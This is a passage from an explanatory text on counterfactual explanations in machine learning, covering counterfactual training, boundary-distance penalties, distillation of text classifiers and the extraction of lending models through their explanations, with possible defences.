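The artificial borrowers, edited reviews and blurred photographs in the last few sections served as extra training examples. Counterfactuals can also be part of the training objective, the formula that the optimiser minimises. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use them this way to improve a model's explanations. Most methods leave the model unchanged and search for a plausible counterfactual. A careful search can avoid absurd counterfactuals, but the model may still have many of them. Altmeyer and colleagues try to train a model that has fewer.

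### The terms of the objective

In each round of training, the program picks some training instances, chooses another class for each at random, and runs a gradient search for a counterfactual in that class. It then adjusts the model's weights to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × size penalty.

The classification loss is the ordinary one, which rewards correct predictions. The divergence is the model's "approve" score for the counterfactual minus its "approve" score for a real approved applicant. Suppose the search turns a refused applicant into someone with no debt and an income of £2 million, whom the model scores at 7, while a real approved applicant scores 4. The divergence is 3, and the optimiser reduces it by lowering the first score and raising the second. Absurdly high incomes then raise the score less in later searches. Once the counterfactuals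 look like real approved applicants, lowering one score and raising the other roughly cancel out.

The adversarial loss uses unfinished counterfactuals, the slightly altered applicants that the search passes through on its way to the boundary. The program keeps the most altered one in which no feature has moved by more than a small limit ε, and trains the model to give it the original applicant's class. This is a standard defence against adversarial examples, and here it takes little extra computation because the search has already produced the cases. The size penalty is the sum of the squares of the two scores in the divergence, and it stops those scores from growing without limit.

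Users can also list features that a person can't change, such as age. The search then leaves age fixed, and the divergence treats the real approved applicant as if they were the same age as the counterfactual. Without this adjustment, a young applicant's counterfactual would look implausible next to older approved applicants, and training could make the model rely on age even more. The adjustment makes the divergence term strengthen only the other features, so age matters relatively less. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear models, assuming that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in every class. Age still affects the decision, and so may a stand-in such as years in work.

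### What the training changed

Altmeyer and colleagues tested small neural networks on nine datasets: four artificial ones with two features each, four tabular ones about income, housing and credit, and one of handwritten digits. The table compares their method with conventional training on the five real datasets. "Distance to real cases" is the average distance from a counterfactual to real instances of the new class. "Cost" is the size of the change when age (or, for digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels) has to stay fixed. The last column gives the share of searches that reached the other class under the same restriction.

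| Dataset | Distance to real cases | Cost | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | No reliable change | No reliable change | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 97% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

A second measure of plausibility, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real instances, improved by 25–63% on the four tabular datasets. Both measures cover only the successful searches. On the credit card data, about a quarter of the searches failed after counterfactual training, and if those were the hard cases, leaving them out makes the averages look better than they should. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would succeed more often, and that a counterfactual requiring very large changes is no use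 to an applicant. They may be right, but a fair comparison would still follow the same applicants under both kinds of training.

The cost figures are also a poor guide to whether the model relies less on age. On Give Me Some Credit, where the cost fell most, a measure of the model's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card data, the sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero, but the cost rose.

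The gains in robustness are clearer. When attackers could shift every feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of some conventionally trained models fell almost to zero, while models trained with counterfactuals remained far more accurate. Using either the divergence or the adversarial loss alone also helped, but the full objective produced the most robust models. Altmeyer and colleagues call their conventional model a weak baseline and don't claim to beat the best methods designed for robustness.

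Accuracy on unaltered test data stayed about the same except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. The paper suggests that meaningless associations had inflated the conventional model's accuracy there. But those associations predicted the outcomes of held-out borrowers, so a bank that stopped using them would make more mistakes, at least until conditions changed.

Searching for counterfactuals makes training slower. A network for the digits took about 15 minutes to train conventionally and 30 to 45 minutes with counterfactuals. In trials on the artificial data, using the method only for the second half of training also worked, so a bank might be able to apply it to a model it already has.

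When counterfactuals are part of the training objective, training succeeds if the model's counterfactuals resemble real cases and require feasible changes. Fidelity to an existing model is not a criterion, because the training changes the model. Accuracy about the world should be preserved, but it is not the aim.

### A penalty for being close to the boundary

Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability through Explainability*, use counterfactuals to improve accuracy. A model overfits when it learns the accidents of its training data, which makes it less accurate on new cases. Its decision boundary bends around individual training instances and so lies close to many of them. Giorgi and colleagues therefore subtract from the loss a multiple of the average distance between instances and their counterfactuals, so that training favours a boundary further from the data. They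 don't require the counterfactuals to be plausible.

Giorgi and colleagues compared the counterfactual penalty with standard remedies for overfitting in five combinations of model and dataset. It had the highest accuracy in four, but its lead over the best alternative was between 0.1 and 1.6 percentage points. It improved accuracy most over no remedy on a pair of image classes, from 66.7% to 74.3%. An ordinary penalty on large weights reached 73.5% there, and results varied by several points between runs. The counterfactual penalty has two settings to tune, while the ordinary one has one. Giorgi and colleagues describe only training and test sets, so they may have tuned on the test data. Training took 13–20% longer than with no remedy for the simpler models and about three and a half times as long for the image network.

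A bank that used this penalty could disadvantage the applicants it refuses, because moving the decision boundary away from them means they have to change more to get a loan.

### Finding a threshold between 0 and 100

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student needs less compute to run and can fit on a phone. Counterfactuals may help train the student because they lie near the teacher's decision boundary.

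Suppose the teacher approves applicants whose credit score, from 0 to 100, is above a threshold that the student has to learn. If the teacher refuses a score of 20 and approves 80, the threshold is somewhere between them, and a student that picks the midpoint, 50, may be wrong by up to 30 points. If the teacher refuses 49 and approves 51, the same choice is wrong by at most 1 point. Adding the teacher's decisions on scores of 5 and 95 would not narrow the range in either case.

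Teacher models usually output probabilities, which changes the calculation a little. For example, the probability of approval might follow an S-shaped logistic curve that rises from about 5% at a score of 20 to 50% at the threshold of 50 and about 95% at 80. One yes-or-no outcome then carries information about the curve's position in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval at that score. This value is 0.249 at a score of 49 and 0.045 at 20, so an outcome at 49 carries more than five times as much information as one at 20.

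*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to linear models with many features and concludes that replacing half of the training cases with counterfactuals reduces the student's expected error. However, the proof assumes that counterfactuals are spread out like ordinary cases in every direction. That can't hold in the direction that crosses the boundary, because the counterfactuals are all close to the boundary. In the example, the scores 49 and 51 locate the threshold but show almost nothing about how steeply the curve rises, while 20 and 80 show the steepness well. Steepness matters to a bank that sets interest rates by the predicted risk, but not to one that only approves or refuses.

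Their second theorem also covers models with curved boundaries. An instance and its counterfactual lie on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary, so that boundary crosses the line between them. If the student classifies both as the teacher does, its boundary must cross the same line. Suppose each pair is at most α apart, and every part of either boundary is within ε of a place where it crosses one of these lines. Then no point on one boundary is further than α + ε from the other. With one feature, ε is zero, so the bound is 2 points for the pair 49 and 51, and 60 points for 20 and 80. A language model represents text with thousands of numbers, and a few dozen pairs can't come near every part of a boundary in that many dimensions, so ε is large and the theorem guarantees little.

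### Distilling a text classifier from a few examples

Hamman and colleagues tested the idea on six collections of short texts, mostly reviews to sort into positive and negative. OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o rewrote each text with as few changes as possible so that its label would change, and the program checked that the teacher's prediction changed too. One student learned from k real texts, and the other from k/2 real texts and their k/2 counterfactuals. The table gives their accuracy on test data, without and with counterfactuals, averaged over five runs.

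| Dataset | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% → 75.8% | 78.9% → 81.2% | 84.6% → 86.0% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 69.3% → 73.9% | 74.7% → 76.9% | 77.1% → 79.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.4% → 83.5% | 89.6% → 89.9% | 91.7% → 91.3% |
| SST2 film reviews | 61.7% → 71.9% | 82.0% → 82.7% | 89.9% → 89.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4% → 74.0% | 87.8% → 87.4% | 91.6% → 91.3% |
| Twitter posts | 58.0% → 62.9% | 69.0% → 75.4% | 80.2% → 78.4% |

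The average gain is 7.2 points with eight texts, 1.9 with 64 and zero with 512. A version of distillation that also matches the models' internal layers showed a similar pattern, with a gain from 76.0% to 86.1% on IMDB at k = 8. Where the accuracies are equal, the second student still needed half as many real texts, which saves money if labels are expensive.

Most of the benefit depended on the teacher's probabilities. On SST2 with 32 texts, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 6.4 points when the student learned from those probabilities, but by only 0.4 points when it learned from the labels alone. The threshold example suggests why. The counterfactual of an ordinary case at 20 is 51, so the labels alone place the boundary somewhere within a range of 31 points. If the teacher also gives a probability of 52% at 51, the student can infer that the boundary is very close to 51.

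Whether the rewritten texts lie near the boundary is less clear. Hamman and colleagues give the example of changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", which a good teacher model should classify as negative with high confidence. They acknowledge that prompting a language model doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual. The student may have gained from training on nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, as with the edited film reviews in the previous section, or from the quality of GPT-4o's writing. A comparison with k/2 new reviews written by GPT-4o would help separate these explanations.

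The theorems are about fidelity, meaning how closely the student matches the teacher, while the table shows accuracy, meaning how often the student is right. If a teacher is right in 90% of cases and a student agrees with it in 95%, the student's accuracy on a two-class task can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's errors, a risk that Hamman and colleagues mention.

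### Hard examples can be bad examples

Real cases near the boundary can be worse training data for a student than cases farther away, so closeness to the boundary is not all that matters. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) found this in *COFFEQA* for models that answer questions about a passage of text. They sorted questions by how narrowly the teacher preferred its chosen words to the next-best ones, then trained students on 100 questions from each third. Students trained on the questions with the narrowest margins had an F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, of 66 out of 100, and the others scored 72 to 73.

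This is compatible with the threshold example, because there every case lies on one line and the teacher is consistent. A narrow margin on a real question may mean that the passage is confusing or that the teacher's answer is wrong. A student trained on one hundred such questions may also learn little about ordinary ones.

Kehelella and Dutta's remedy is to pair each hard question with a counterfactual. A language model edits the passage so that it supports another answer, for example by changing the year in which a bridge opened. The program keeps the edit only if the teacher gives the new answer and depends on the edited passage to do so. With Google's T5 models, the method raised the average F1 from 66.4 to 69.3 against the correct answers (accuracy) and from 68.5 to 71.5 against the teacher's answers (fidelity).

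The comparison gives the method an advantage, however, because the student without counterfactuals was trained on the questions with the narrowest margins, already known to be the worst choice. With 128 training examples, the average F1 was 65.4 without counterfactuals and 68.0 with them. Both are below the 72 to 73 that students reached with 100 easier questions and no counterfactuals. The settings of the two experiments may differ, but choosing easier questions looks like the better remedy.

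### Copying a model through its explanations

An outsider who can query a bank's model can use it as a teacher to train a copy without the bank's consent. Security researchers call this model extraction. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji et al., 2020) defines a version in which the attacker submits cases, collects the predictions and counterfactuals, and trains a substitute on both. Each counterfactual comes with its own outcome, so it is an extra labelled case, and a service that returns several different counterfactuals per query supplies several extra cases.

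In the threshold example, an attacker who knows that the bank refuses a score of 20 and approves a score of 80 can halve the range with each further query, so five more queries narrow it to less than 2 points. A single counterfactual for the score of 20 gives the threshold almost exactly.

With more features, one explanation can reveal more. An earlier section described a bank that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £5,000. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance was an income of £31,000 and a debt of £3,000. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so these two points fix the whole line. The bank approves anyone whose income is at least twice their debt plus £25,000. An attacker who knows that the model is linear and how the bank measures distance needs no second query. If the bank minimises the summed distance instead, the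 explanation changes only the debt, to £2,500. This gives the attacker just one point on the line, but the explanation for a refused applicant with a different income gives a second.

Other models take more queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that attackers can efficiently copy decision trees and tree ensembles when the explanations are provably the nearest counterfactuals, because each one then reveals that every closer case gets the same decision as the query instance. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed for a complete copy is still unknown for many other kinds of model.

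Attackers also have to allow for the fact that counterfactuals often lie closer to the decision boundary than the inputs they explain. A substitute model trained on a refusal at 20 and its counterfactual approval at 51 may put its threshold about halfway between them, at 35.5, when the true threshold is 50. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, describes an attack that solves this by requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. That query returns a point such as 49, and the attacker trains on 49 and 51. The review also reports that attacks needed fewer queries with explanations than with predictions alone.

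An attacker usually wants fidelity, which means that the copy gives the same outputs as the original, including its mistakes. Someone who wants to know which false applications the bank would approve needs such a copy. An auditor looking for discrimination needs one too, so any defence that stops attackers also hinders outside scrutiny. A rival lender that wants to predict repayment needs accuracy instead, and would do better with the bank's records of who repaid than with its decisions.

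### Defences and their price

European law prevents banks from simply withholding explanations, and switching to another kind of explanation may not protect their models from being copied. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of copying models for tabular data, cites earlier work in which gradient-based explanations were enough to reconstruct linear models exactly, and other work in which feature-importance scores made copying easier.

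One proposed defence is to make explanations less exact, as the anonymised counterfactuals described earlier do. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output depends very little on any one person's record. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) studies whether this noise also hinders copying through counterfactuals. *Cutpurse* describes related research as finding a trade-off between privacy leakage, model performance and explanation quality.

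The effect of noise depends on where the bank adds it. Noise added during training protects the borrowers in the training data, but an attacker can still copy the finished model's decision boundary. Noise added to the explanations obscures the boundary's exact position, but an applicant who is told to reach 48 when the threshold is 50 will be refused again. This harms applicants more than attackers, because an attacker can average many answers, while most applicants get only one. If the noise is independent each time, the average of 25 answers has a fifth of the error of a single answer.

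Because of that difference in numbers, a bank could limit how many explanations each person can request. The limit would barely affect honest applicants, who need only a few counterfactuals per refusal, but it works only if the bank can tell real applicants from invented ones.
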